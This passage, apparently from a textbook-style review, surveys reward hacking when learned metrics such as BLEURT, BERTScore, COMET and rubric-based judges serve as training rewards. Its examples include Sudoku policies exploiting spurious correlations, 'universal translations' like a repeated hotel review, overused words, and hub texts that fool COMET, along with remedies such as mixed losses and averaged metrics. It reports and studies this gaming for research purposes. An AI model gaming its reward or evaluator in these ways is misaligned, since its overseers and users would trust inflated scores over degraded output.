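Even correctly labelled data can mislead a classifier if it contains a *spurious correlation*, where some feature of the text goes with high quality without causing it. The product words in the Amazon reviews were an example. In their second Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues used 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, correctly labelled. The last row of a valid grid never contains a repeated digit, but the last row of 99.9% of the invalid grids did. A classifier could therefore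 label almost every grid correctly by checking only the last row. Their trained classifier scored 99.9% on the test set.

The table shows what the policy wrote during the first 1,500 steps of training, with the average reward for each group.

| Last nine digits | Valid grids | Average reward | Invalid grids | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 9,638 | 0.999 | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Repeats | 0 | – | 13,053 | 0.670 |

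Most outputs avoided repeats, and 92.8% of those were invalid. A policy that had learned to fill the last row properly could gain an average of only 0.016 more by getting the rest of the grid right.

The same thing happened in Chinese-to-English translation, where nobody had planted anything. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on translations in which experts had marked up to five of the worst errors. The scorer estimated whether each token lay outside any error, and the reward for a translation was the sum of these estimates. Experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, since ellipses are seldom errors. The scorer learned to give an ellipsis almost the full reward, and by the end of training more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained one.

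The reward went up throughout. BLEU, which played no part in the reward, never exceeded 21.0 in any run, compared with 23.1 for the model before this training. BLEU is a crude measure, and a drop of about two points wouldn't prove much alone, but the outputs were clearly worse too. In another run the policy began to use the word "conduct" often. The word made up 0.01% of the tokens in the labelled data and was free of marked errors about 95% of the time. Countries that had reported evidence of Zika transmission became countries that "have been able to conduct the evidence", and parents who complained on Facebook after a sports day "have been able to conduct the campaign day".

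Pang and colleagues suspect that if the overused word were banned, the policy would learn other patterns that exploit the scorer, perhaps harder to spot ones. The overused wording did change from run to run, and a further run overused "in accordance with". This supports their suspicion, since it suggests that the scorer had many such weaknesses and that chance decided which one a policy learned to exploit.

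### Text unlike the scorer's training data

Sometimes the policy starts to write a kind of text that is absent from the labelled data. This is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. The scorer still returns a score for such text, but no labels for similar text constrain that score.

In the third Sudoku experiment, every labelled grid ended in 1. The classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on the test set. It wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. After the policy was trained with this classifier as the reward, fewer than 10% of its grids were valid, though the reward again rose above 0.8.

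Pang and colleagues found two natural examples. One was a summarisation task in which the summary must be true to every article in a group. The reward was a classifier that judged, with 79% accuracy, whether an article supported a summary. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had two or fewer.

This is the least clear of their cases. They concede that a nearly empty summary is arguably supported by any article, since it makes no claim that could be false. If so, the classifier may have been right, and the problem was that the reward measured only faithfulness. A better classifier would have rejected the Sudoku grids but wouldn't have helped here.

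The other example used the learned metric BLEURT as the reward for translating German into English. Of the 247,157 rated translations in BLEURT's training data, only 58 were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences had already occurred in the same text. Only 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. The data therefore contained almost no human ratings of long, repetitive translations.

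Training raised the average BLEURT score on the whole test set from 63.9 to 65.5 out of 100. But BLEURT didn't penalise repetition in translations of sources longer than 180 tokens. During training, highly repetitive translations of these sources averaged 42.7, and those with little repetition averaged 42.3. Repetition grew as the score rose, and one output repeated "and then, you know" over and over. Using a larger KL coefficient to keep the policy closer to the reference policy didn't stop this.

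The gain on shorter texts may have been real. Someone reading a random sample of translations would have seen few long ones and could have concluded that training had worked.

### Why test accuracy misses these failures

Researchers normally test a scorer on examples held back from its labelled data. Accuracy on that test is an average over kinds of text, weighted by how common each kind is in the data:

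$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_k (\text{share of kind } k)\times(\text{accuracy on kind } k).$$

A kind of text that makes up 0.05% of the data can lower the average by at most 0.05 percentage points, even if the scorer gets every instance wrong. Mislabelled data hides even that loss, because the test examples have the same wrong labels. When the Sudoku classifier accepted an invalid grid ending in 7, the test counted it as a correct answer. In the second experiment, the test contained hardly any invalid grids without repeats in the last row, and in the third it had no grids ending in 2 to 9.

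Training then leads the policy to write more of whatever scores well, so a kind of text that made up 0.05% of the test can become 85% of the text being scored. In the first Sudoku experiment, the average reward was at least 0.8 but at most 15% of the grids were valid, so the invalid grids must have averaged at least 0.76. The classifier's parameters had not changed since it scored 99.3%.

Recent studies with much larger scorers find the same gap. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A language model checked each answer against a list of criteria and rewarded the answer for those it met. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the same answers. On answers produced before training, a weak scorer wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as a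 strong one. Over the whole of training, it wrongly credited about seven times as many. Among newly credited medical criteria, the share credited by mistake rose from 39% to 65% with the weak scorer but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

Training with a more accurate scorer can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using scorers that picked the better of two stories. Scorers that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories than scorers that chose immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the less accurate kind of scorer reached the higher peak quality. They also saved one reasoning scorer at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later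 version with 82.3%.

These quality ratings came from another language model, which had learned from Reddit votes on stories. It answered immediately, as the winning scorers did, and this may have favoured them. When a different and much larger model compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the policies trained with the quick scorers in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The finding that accuracy fails to predict the outcome is better supported than the finding about which kind of scorer is better.

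### Small models and deliberate settings

Pang and colleagues set out to show that the problem exists in text generation, and they acknowledge that their experiments show little about how often it occurs. They leave how easily it arises to later work. In the Sudoku experiments, they built the flaws into the data themselves and tuned the training for the highest reward, which also brings the flaws out. Their models were small even for the time. The Sudoku policy had 43,000 parameters and the largest translation model had 83 million, while current language models have billions.

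OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an accidental correlation in the company's deployed models. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses. The cause was a reward for a playful style, used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward was higher for outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs without them for the same task. The personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

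The habit then spread to outputs where the reward had never applied. Mentions of goblins grew at nearly the same rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI found many in the examples used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training examples, which is similar to the best-of-8 calculation. The harm was slight, and people noticed because goblins are funny. Overuse of "in accordance with" by a model that rewrites business letters might go unnoticed for much longer.

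### Whether larger models exploit scorers more

The evidence is mixed on whether larger policies exploit a scorer's errors more. A larger policy might find the errors sooner because it can produce a wider range of text, but it might also rely on them less because it can earn the reward by rewriting well.

Pang and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more and ended up with lower true rewards than weaker agents, in tasks such as traffic control and a video game. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy can be too weak to exploit an error because it never produces the text that triggers the error. In the story-writing experiments, policies of four sizes trained with a scorer that reasoned before giving a score. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality but declined after about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked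 around step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when training ended around step 460. With a scorer that answered at once, larger policies simply did better.

Other studies find that larger policies exploit the scorer about as much as smaller ones, or less. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weak scorer, the share of new credits that were mistaken started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had at 7 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models on images and text, found less reward hacking in larger models, but with its better reward the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters.

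In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied the size of both the policy and the scorer. The policies solved school maths problems, and the scorer judged each solution without access to the correct answer. The table gives the rise in the scorer's acceptance of wrong solutions late in training, as a percentage of the largest possible rise.

| Scorer size (parameters) | Policy with 0.5 billion | Policy with 1.5 billion |
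|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 98% | 97% |
| 3 billion | 82% | 65% |
| 7 billion | 37% | 41% |

Tripling the size of the policy had a modest effect, raising the figure in some rows and lowering it in others. The size of the scorer mattered far more, but only within one family of models. With the smaller policy, the figure reached 67% and 85% under two scorers from other developers that were similar in size to the family's largest.

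None of these studies trained a model to rewrite text, and Gupta and Joshi note that experiments like these rarely use policies above 32 billion parameters. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The results favour improving the scorer over relying on a larger policy not to exploit scoring errors. However, even the strong scorer in the medical experiments was wrong about at least 15% of the criteria it credited the policy with newly meeting.

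## What happens when each metric becomes the training target

Pang and colleagues' experiments leave open whether a different metric would have been safer than BLEURT. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared metrics in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained a translation model on human translations, then fine-tuned a separate copy to raise each metric while tracking all the others. They did this for translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions.

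The researchers tested BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, BARTScore and UniTE. BARTScore is the log-probability that BART, a language model, assigns to one text given another. UniTE is a learned metric similar to COMET. One version uses the output and the reference text, and another also uses the source.

### Minimum risk training

The fine-tuning method was minimum risk training, which is older than GRPO but works in a similar way. The *risk* is the average loss of the model's translations, where the loss $\Delta$ falls as the metric rises (it could be 1 minus the score). For sources $x$ with reference texts $y$, and a model with parameters $\theta$,

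$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y\in\mathcal{Y}(x)}P(\hat y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y,y).$$

The inner sum runs over every possible translation $\hat y$, which is too many to compute. Yan and colleagues instead summed over 12 candidates per source, which they found with beam search, a procedure that looks for the model's most probable outputs.

Suppose three candidates score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, and their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected score is 0.71. Differentiating the risk shows that training pushes each candidate's log-probability in proportion to its probability times the gap between its score and 0.71. The pushes are −0.005, +0.027 and −0.022. As in GRPO, above-average outputs become more likely. But minimum risk training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small advantage in score gives only a small push. A large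 advantage also gives only a small push if the candidate is improbable.

### Results from English to German

For each metric, Yan and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored highest on it. The table shows how each version's scores changed relative to the model before fine-tuning. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
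|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference) | +19% | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +3% |
| UniTE (source and reference) | +22% | −39% | −15% | −2% | −4% |

Training on BLEURT or BARTScore reduced the model's BLEU score from 28.4 to zero, so its output shared practically no word sequences with the reference texts. Training on BERTScore avoided this collapse but changed very little.

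COMET and UniTE are harder to judge. Yan and colleagues consider them more robust because the other metrics moved smoothly during training. They suggest that BLEU fell because the translations expressed the same meaning in different words. That is plausible for COMET, because training on it also raised BLEURT and both versions of UniTE. It is less convincing for the version of UniTE that reads the source, because training on it lowered BLEU from 28.4 to 17.3 and reduced every other metric outside the UniTE family, including COMET. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the drop in scores came from harmless rewording.

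### A hotel review as a universal translation

The model trained on BLEURT gave nearly the same German hotel review as its translation of more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences. It produced one version for 689 sentences and another, with one letter capitalised, for 386. The review says that the hotel's location was basically excellent and the staff largely obliging, then repeats both points in slightly different words. Both times, the German word for "helpful" is written as a non-word, roughly "helphelpful".

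Yan and colleagues call such a text a *universal translation*, because it scores well against any reference text. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

They attribute the review's content to the parallel texts used to train the translation model, which contain many near-identical hotel reviews with sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable." The model could therefore already produce such text easily, and training reinforced it because BLEURT scored it highly. They also suspect that BLEURT scored these sentences too highly because its own training data overlaps with translation corpora, but they didn't test this.

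Training on BARTScore produced a different kind of universal translation. The German-to-English model's most frequent output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times. It gave one such string for 141 test sentences and a shorter one for 137. BARTScore depends on the probability a language model assigns to a text, and repeated simple words are easy to predict. Yan and colleagues also tried a version of BARTScore that measures only the probability of the reference text given the output. Training on that version produced universal suffixes, which are strings that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

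Early stopping based on BLEURT, the training metric, wouldn't have helped, because the score was highest when the model was writing hotel reviews. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 training steps, compared with 550 for COMET and 100 for BERTScore.

BLEURT did much less harm in translation into English. The table gives the changes in each direction after training on it.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
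|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |

Someone who tested BLEURT only on translation into English might have concluded that it was safe. Even for that task, the averages may hide failures like the repetitive translations of long sources that Pang and colleagues found.

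### Why matching words against a reference text resists collapse

Training on BERTScore didn't lower BLEU by more than 2% in any of the six directions. Part of the explanation is that BERTScore compares every token in each text with its closest match in the other. If the reference text is about an election and the output is a hotel review, most tokens in both texts have no good match. To score well, a universal translation would have to resemble thousands of unrelated reference texts at once. BLEURT has no such requirement built in, so its score doesn't necessarily fall when the words don't correspond.

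*Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia, 2020) measured how well one fixed sentence can score. "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", used as the caption for every image in a test set, got a BERTScore of 0.373, compared with 0.628 for a real captioning model. On a set of videos, "A man is working out in front of a group of people" got 0.500, and a trained model got 0.605. These gaps are smaller than one would hope, partly because captions resemble one another more than news sentences do. However, Caglayan and colleagues had picked the sentences for their BLEU, so a search for high BERTScore might have found better ones. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (2022) reports that a simple trigger text can get a higher BERTScore than any automatic summariser. So texts that fool BERTScore exist, even though minimum risk training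 didn't find them.

The starting point probably also matters. Ordinary training already teaches a model to reproduce the words of human translations, which is nearly what BERTScore rewards. That left little to gain, and BERTScore peaked almost at once. Word matching can't be the only thing that prevents collapse, because COMET doesn't match words either, and training on it didn't cause a collapse in any direction.

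BERTScore against the source lacks this protection, because the policy can copy the source but not the reference text. Training on it could produce a model that returns each post unchanged or nearly so. Counting repeated sentences, which immediately exposes the hotel review, would miss this copying because the outputs would all differ from one another.

### Mixing in ordinary training

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English-to-German model trained with BLEURT. One was to keep some ordinary training in the mix, with the loss

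$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}$ is the risk, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood, the usual loss for training on human translations. It is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words of the human translation, so a model that always writes the hotel review has a very high loss. If the probability of a typical token in the human translation falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises from 0.7 to 6.9, while the BLEURT score can rise by only a few tenths more.

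The other metrics fell less as the share of ordinary training grew. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics rose. Yan and colleagues also looked at the model trained on BLEURT alone, at a point before it collapsed. It had improved more on the learned metrics than the model trained on the mixture, but its BLEU and BERTScore had already fallen.

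This remedy needs a human-written version of each source, which Ziegenbein and colleagues didn't have for inappropriate arguments.

### Averaging two metrics

The other remedy was to train on BLEURT combined with a second metric. Suppose a genuine translation scores 0.72 on BLEURT and 0.60 on BERTScore, while the hotel review scores 0.87 and −0.05. (All of these scores are invented except the 0.87.) The review scores higher on BLEURT alone, but its average is 0.41, compared with 0.66 for the translation. Exploiting a flaw in one metric then raises the average only if the gain on that metric is larger than the loss on the other.

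Combining BLEURT with BERTScore clearly improved COMET and UniTE and roughly preserved BLEU and BERTScore. Combining BLEURT with COMET worked at least as well. COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%, slightly more than COMET had risen when it was the only target, and this time BLEU didn't fall. That is surprisingly good, given that BLEURT was the metric behind the hotel review. BERTScore could correct BLEURT even though both are built on BERT-type models, presumably because they turn the models' vectors into a score in such different ways.

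To check that the universal translations had gone, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the output sentences. If a sentence makes up a fraction $f_s$ of the outputs, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_s f_s\log_2 f_s.$$

The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, about the same as if it had used 96 different sentences equally often. With either combination, the entropy rose to 11.55, the same as for the human translations. This is the highest possible value for a test set of 3003 sentences ($\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$), so hardly any output occurred twice. But a model that wrote different nonsense for every source would also get 11.55, so the evidence that the translations were good has to come from the other metrics.

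Yan and colleagues point out that those metrics may share undiscovered faults. Their method detects a flaw only when the metrics disagree, so if all of them overrate the same bad text, training on any of them will look like an improvement. Averaging the metrics would not correct this, because the average would overrate that text too.

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) later found such a fault in COMET. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, they report a single string, a jumble of several scripts, that averaged 79.1 on COMET when used as the Japanese translation of every sentence in a test set. Real translations by M2M100, a small general translation model, averaged 71.4. On chrF, which counts shared character sequences, the string scored 2.7 and the real translations 21.4. Deguchi and colleagues used a different version of COMET and searched for the string deliberately,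 so training might not find it. Still, their result shows that when minimum risk training finds no universal translations for a metric, this is only weak evidence that none exist.

### Combined metrics in later translation systems

Later work on translation with larger models often combines metrics. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by GRPO, with BLEU, CometKiwi or their sum as the reward. The scores are for English-to-Chinese translation. XCOMET, another learned metric, was not part of any of the rewards.

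| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Sum | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training on CometKiwi alone lowered BLEU by eight points. Training on the sum of BLEU and CometKiwi gave slightly higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone and kept about two thirds of the gain in CometKiwi. Whether the sum is the better reward depends on how much one trusts XCOMET, which gives a higher score to the model trained on CometKiwi alone. XCOMET is closely related to CometKiwi, so it is not a fully independent check.

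Averaging can also work without reference texts. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) gave equal weight to CometKiwi and LaBSE, which compares sentence vectors across languages. The two scores correlated at only 0.53 on a sample of translations, so each added information. LaBSE would give an untranslated copy a perfect score. But copying can't have spread far, because translations into all 13 languages moved closer to the human references on chrF++, a variant of chrF. The one suspicious case was Yoruba with the larger of two models, where chrF++ rose by 0.12 points but a separate version of COMET fell. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect reward hacking there, though both changes are tiny.

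Combining several metrics into one reward doesn't guarantee better translations. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes models trained with five rewards, including two quality estimation models, chrF and a judge of naturalness. Professional translators then marked errors in the output for ten language pairs, with lower scores meaning fewer or less serious errors. Compared with the general model it came from, the largest model scored better in seven pairs, about the same in the two with German as the target, and worse from Japanese to English. Its Japanese-to-English score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because of mistranslated names, although other kinds of error became less common. Learned metrics are known to be weak on names, so several of the rewards may have shared this fault. The supervised training before the reward stage could also have caused it,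 since the evaluation covered both stages together. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combined a learned metric, a language model's rating and a terminology check, but outputs still tended to become repetitive late in training.

### Safe scores that teach the model little

BERTScore behaved well in the English-to-German table, but the gain was only 0.7%. *BERTTune* (Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi, 2021) also found small gains after training translation models directly on a differentiable form of BERTScore. Across four language pairs, the largest improvements were 0.76 points of BERTScore and 0.58 points of BLEU.

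*Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya, 2022) tested eight metrics as rewards for translating German into English. Each run included ordinary training, with a weight of 0.3, and was stopped early, and nothing collapsed. Training on BERTScore improved all eight metrics slightly, and raised BERTScore itself from 58.47 to 58.80. Training on BLEURT raised BERTScore further, to 58.92. Training on STS-BERT, a BERT model trained on human ratings of how similar two sentences are, raised it most, to 59.10.

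STS-BERT was the best reward on most of the metrics, even though its correlation with human ratings of translations was only 0.61, compared with 0.76 for BERTScore and 0.86 for BLEURT. Here too, a score's agreement with people on a fixed set of texts failed to predict how useful it would be in training. The differences in results between the rewards were small, though, and Nakatani and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the resulting translations.

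The clearest case of a safe score with no benefit comes from *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, where the task was to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. They compared BERTScore with two rewards based on questions about the original text. A language model answered each question using only the reconstruction, and a judge model graded the answer. *Gist* questions asked about the main idea, and *detail* questions mostly asked for something specific.

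| Reward | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

BERTScore compared each reconstruction with the original text, which the model never saw and so couldn't copy. Training on BERTScore did no visible damage. None of the resulting outputs was highly repetitive, compared with 3.1% after training on gist. But BERTScore itself didn't rise, and the gist and detail scores fell slightly, though probably because of noise. When Zhao and colleagues repeated training with a different reward and five random seeds, the gain in gist varied with a standard deviation of 0.010, more than the fall of 0.007 here.

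These results come from a single round of training, and the same judge model supplied both the question-based rewards and the final grades, which may inflate the grades of the models trained on the gist and detail rewards. Even so, a designer who chose BERTScore because it rarely causes collapse would have ended up with a model no better than the one they started with. If they had then used BERTScore to choose among the finished models, they would have rejected the two whose reconstructions preserved more of the original's content.

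## Weighting similarity against the target property

When the reward includes similarity to the source, designers usually need a second score to stop the policy from copying, and they have to choose how much each score counts. In a 2024 study of debate posts, Ziegenbein and colleagues trained models at four weightings and asked people to judge the results.

### The weighted sum and its two bad extremes

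For a source $x$ and a rewrite $\hat y$, the reward is

$$r(x,\hat y)=\alpha\,c_{\text{sim}}(x,\hat y)+(1-\alpha)\,c_{\text{app}}(\hat y).$$

Here $c_{\text{sim}}$ is the rescaled BERTScore between the rewrite and its source, and $c_{\text{app}}$ is a classifier's estimate of how appropriate the rewrite is for a debate. Appropriateness is broader than politeness. An argument can also fail because its writer isn't open to other views, or because nobody can follow the reasoning. Alpha, between 0 and 1, is the weight on similarity. During training, Ziegenbein and colleagues also subtracted a KL term,

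$$R(x,\hat y)=r(x,\hat y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(\hat y\mid x)}{\pi^{PRT}(\hat y\mid x)},$$

which lowers the reward as the policy $\pi^{RL}$ moves away from the prompted model $\pi^{PRT}$ that it started from.

An exact copy of an inappropriate post scores 1 for similarity and about 0 for appropriateness, so its reward is about $\alpha$. A polite remark unrelated to the post scores about 0 for similarity and about 1 for appropriateness, so its reward is about $1-\alpha$. A useful rewrite needs a higher reward than either. At equal weights, its two scores must add up to more than 1.

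Suppose the post is "Only an IDIOT would ban plastic bottles, they cost nothing!!!" The table compares three invented rewrites with invented scores.

| Rewrite | Similarity | Appropriateness | Reward at α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an idiot would ban plastic bottles, they cost nothing. | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.55 | **0.76** |
| Banning plastic bottles would be a mistake, because they are so cheap. | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | **0.68** | 0.63 |
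| There are many views on plastic bottles, and each deserves respect. | 0.15 | 0.98 | **0.81** | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The empty remark scores highest when alpha is below about 0.34, the sensible rewrite when alpha is between about 0.34 and 0.65, and the barely edited insult when alpha is above about 0.65. A small change in alpha can therefore replace the top-scoring output with a very different one if it crosses a threshold, but otherwise leaves the same output on top.

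Some compromises never earn the highest reward. For example, "Only a fool would ban plastic bottles, since they cost so little" might score 0.72 and 0.45. At any alpha, at least one of the other three versions earns more, even though a writer who wanted to keep some of the heated tone might well choose this compromise.

### Data, starting model and training

Ziegenbein and colleagues took their training arguments from two older collections of online debate. They filtered these by length and removed topics that also appeared in their evaluation corpus, which left 49,417 arguments. An ensemble of five classifiers, trained on 2,191 human-labelled arguments, marked 35,537 of the 49,417 as inappropriate, and only these were used for training.

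To find a starting model, the researchers compared four language models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, with and without worked examples in the prompt. An instruction-tuned version of LLaMA gave the best balance. The researchers prompted it to make the argument more appropriate with only minimal changes. They then ran PPO once for each weighting, with each run lasting 25,000 steps, or 3.2 million sampled rewrites.

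The paper lists four values of alpha: 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. In its equation, alpha is the weight on similarity, but one of the four models was trained on appropriateness alone, so the listed values must be weights on appropriateness. The tables below give the weight on similarity, which is 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 or 0.

### Automatic scores at each weighting

The test set had 225 inappropriate arguments. Five native English speakers wrote the human rewrites, 45 each. "Flipped" is the share of arguments that a classifier judged appropriate after rewriting. Edit similarity is high when most of the words stay in place, and perplexity is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability.

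| Rewrites | Flipped | BERTScore | Edit similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98.0 |
| Starting model | 0.621 | 0.620 | 0.394 | 38.1 |
| Similarity weight 0.6 | 0.373 | 0.808 | 0.731 | 44.4 |
| Similarity weight 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.471 | 0.299 | 29.2 |
| Similarity weight 0.4 | 0.933 | 0.359 | 0.114 | 28.5 |
| Appropriateness only | 0.960 | 0.253 | 0.048 | 21.3 |
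| Human | 0.773 | 0.391 | 0.180 | 56.2 |

As intended, the models flipped more arguments and kept less of the source as the weight on similarity fell. The share of arguments flipped rose most when the weight dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, where it more than doubled.

The human rewrites suggest why. If the share of them that flipped from inappropriate to appropriate stands in for their average appropriateness score, they would outscore both an exact copy and an unrelated polite remark only when alpha, the weight on similarity, is between about 0.37 and 0.56. At 0.6, a copy scores 0.60 and the human rewrites score 0.54. Training at that weight therefore rewards leaving most of the post unchanged, and the model trained this way did so. Given a post that called for a "dumb Texan" and Tony Blair to face trial for war crimes, it corrected a single word and left the insult in place.

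Making the arguments more polite wasn't enough to make them appropriate. CoEdIT, a general editing model prompted for polite rewrites, changed only 32% of them from inappropriate to appropriate.

The starting model's figures need care because they are identical to those from the earlier comparison of prompted models. They can't come from the 225 test arguments, since the reported flipped share falls between the 0.618 that 139 flipped arguments would give and the 0.622 that 140 would give. In the 2026 follow-up, Ziegenbein and colleagues tested the starting model and the four trained models again on 225 arguments. The flipped share was 0.329 for the starting model, 0.551 for the model trained with equal weights and 0.720 for the model trained for appropriateness alone. Training therefore raised the score, although every figure is lower than in 2024.

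At a similarity weight of 0.4, the flipped share fell from 0.933 to 0.547, but the follow-up calls the differences slight and attributes them to the formatting needed to compare edits. If formatting alone explains the drop, the classifier's labels depended heavily on details that readers would hardly notice.

These are also weak tests of the trained models, because the evaluation was so close to the reward. BERTScore made up half of both. The reward's appropriateness classifier was one of five, each trained on a different fold of the same human-labelled corpus. For evaluation, the researchers used whichever of the five hadn't been trained on the argument. This prevents a classifier from reproducing a memorised label, but five classifiers with the same design and overlapping training data probably share many of their mistakes, so a rewrite that exploits one may well get an undeservedly high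 score from the others.

### What readers preferred

Fifteen native English speakers then judged the rewrites. In one study they rated appropriateness, preservation of meaning and fluency from 1 to 5. In another they compared rewrites of the same post in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to calculate a ranking from 1 (best) to 6.

| Rewrites | Appropriateness | Meaning | Fluency | Average rank | Ranked first |
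|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| Similarity weight 0.6 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 | 0.4% |
| Similarity weight 0.5 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 4.01 | 2.7% |
| Similarity weight 0.4 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 2.43 | 29.3% |
| Appropriateness only | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 | 44.9% |
| Human | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 | 19.6% |

Readers most liked the model trained only on appropriateness. They preferred it even to the human rewrites, although they gave it the lowest rating for meaning. They least liked the model that stayed closest to the source.

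Closeness to an inappropriate post has little value in itself. BERTScore compares misspellings, capitals and insults along with everything else, so removing them lowers the score. Human writers replaced most of the words, and their rewrites had a BERTScore of only 0.391, yet readers gave the rewrites 3.48 for meaning. A rewrite needs to keep the claim and the reasons, which BERTScore measures only roughly. A designer might do better to set a minimum for similarity than to maximise it.

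This result doesn't show that meaning hardly matters. The readers were told to act as moderators and choose the rewrite better suited to a debate, which encourages them to put appropriateness first. Fluency may also explain part of the result, because the six sets of rewrites rank in the same order on fluency as on appropriateness. The readers also didn't agree closely with one another (the correlation was 0.31).

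Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they thought of the rewrites. One writer argued that a woman who becomes pregnant through rape should give the child up for adoption, since the child isn't at fault. At a similarity weight of 0.4, the model rewrote the post to say that every woman has the right to make this decision for herself. A moderator might find that suitable, but the writer would be appalled. Some readers commented on rewrites that reversed or neutralised the original stance. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe these cases as rare and more of a problem with short posts. They accept that the writer's view could differ, but defend their choice of readers because readers are the ones inappropriate posts may harm.

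### Later evidence on the same preference

The 2026 follow-up found a similar preference with a newer model. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to suggest separate edits to an argument, then fed its output back to it for further rounds. Over eleven rounds, BERTScore against the original fell from 0.742 to 0.499 and the flipped share rose from 0.422 to 0.662. Three native speakers compared versions of 100 arguments and ranked the eleven-round version first 82% of the time. The researchers warn that repeated editing pushes the text towards generic appropriateness and away from what the writer meant.

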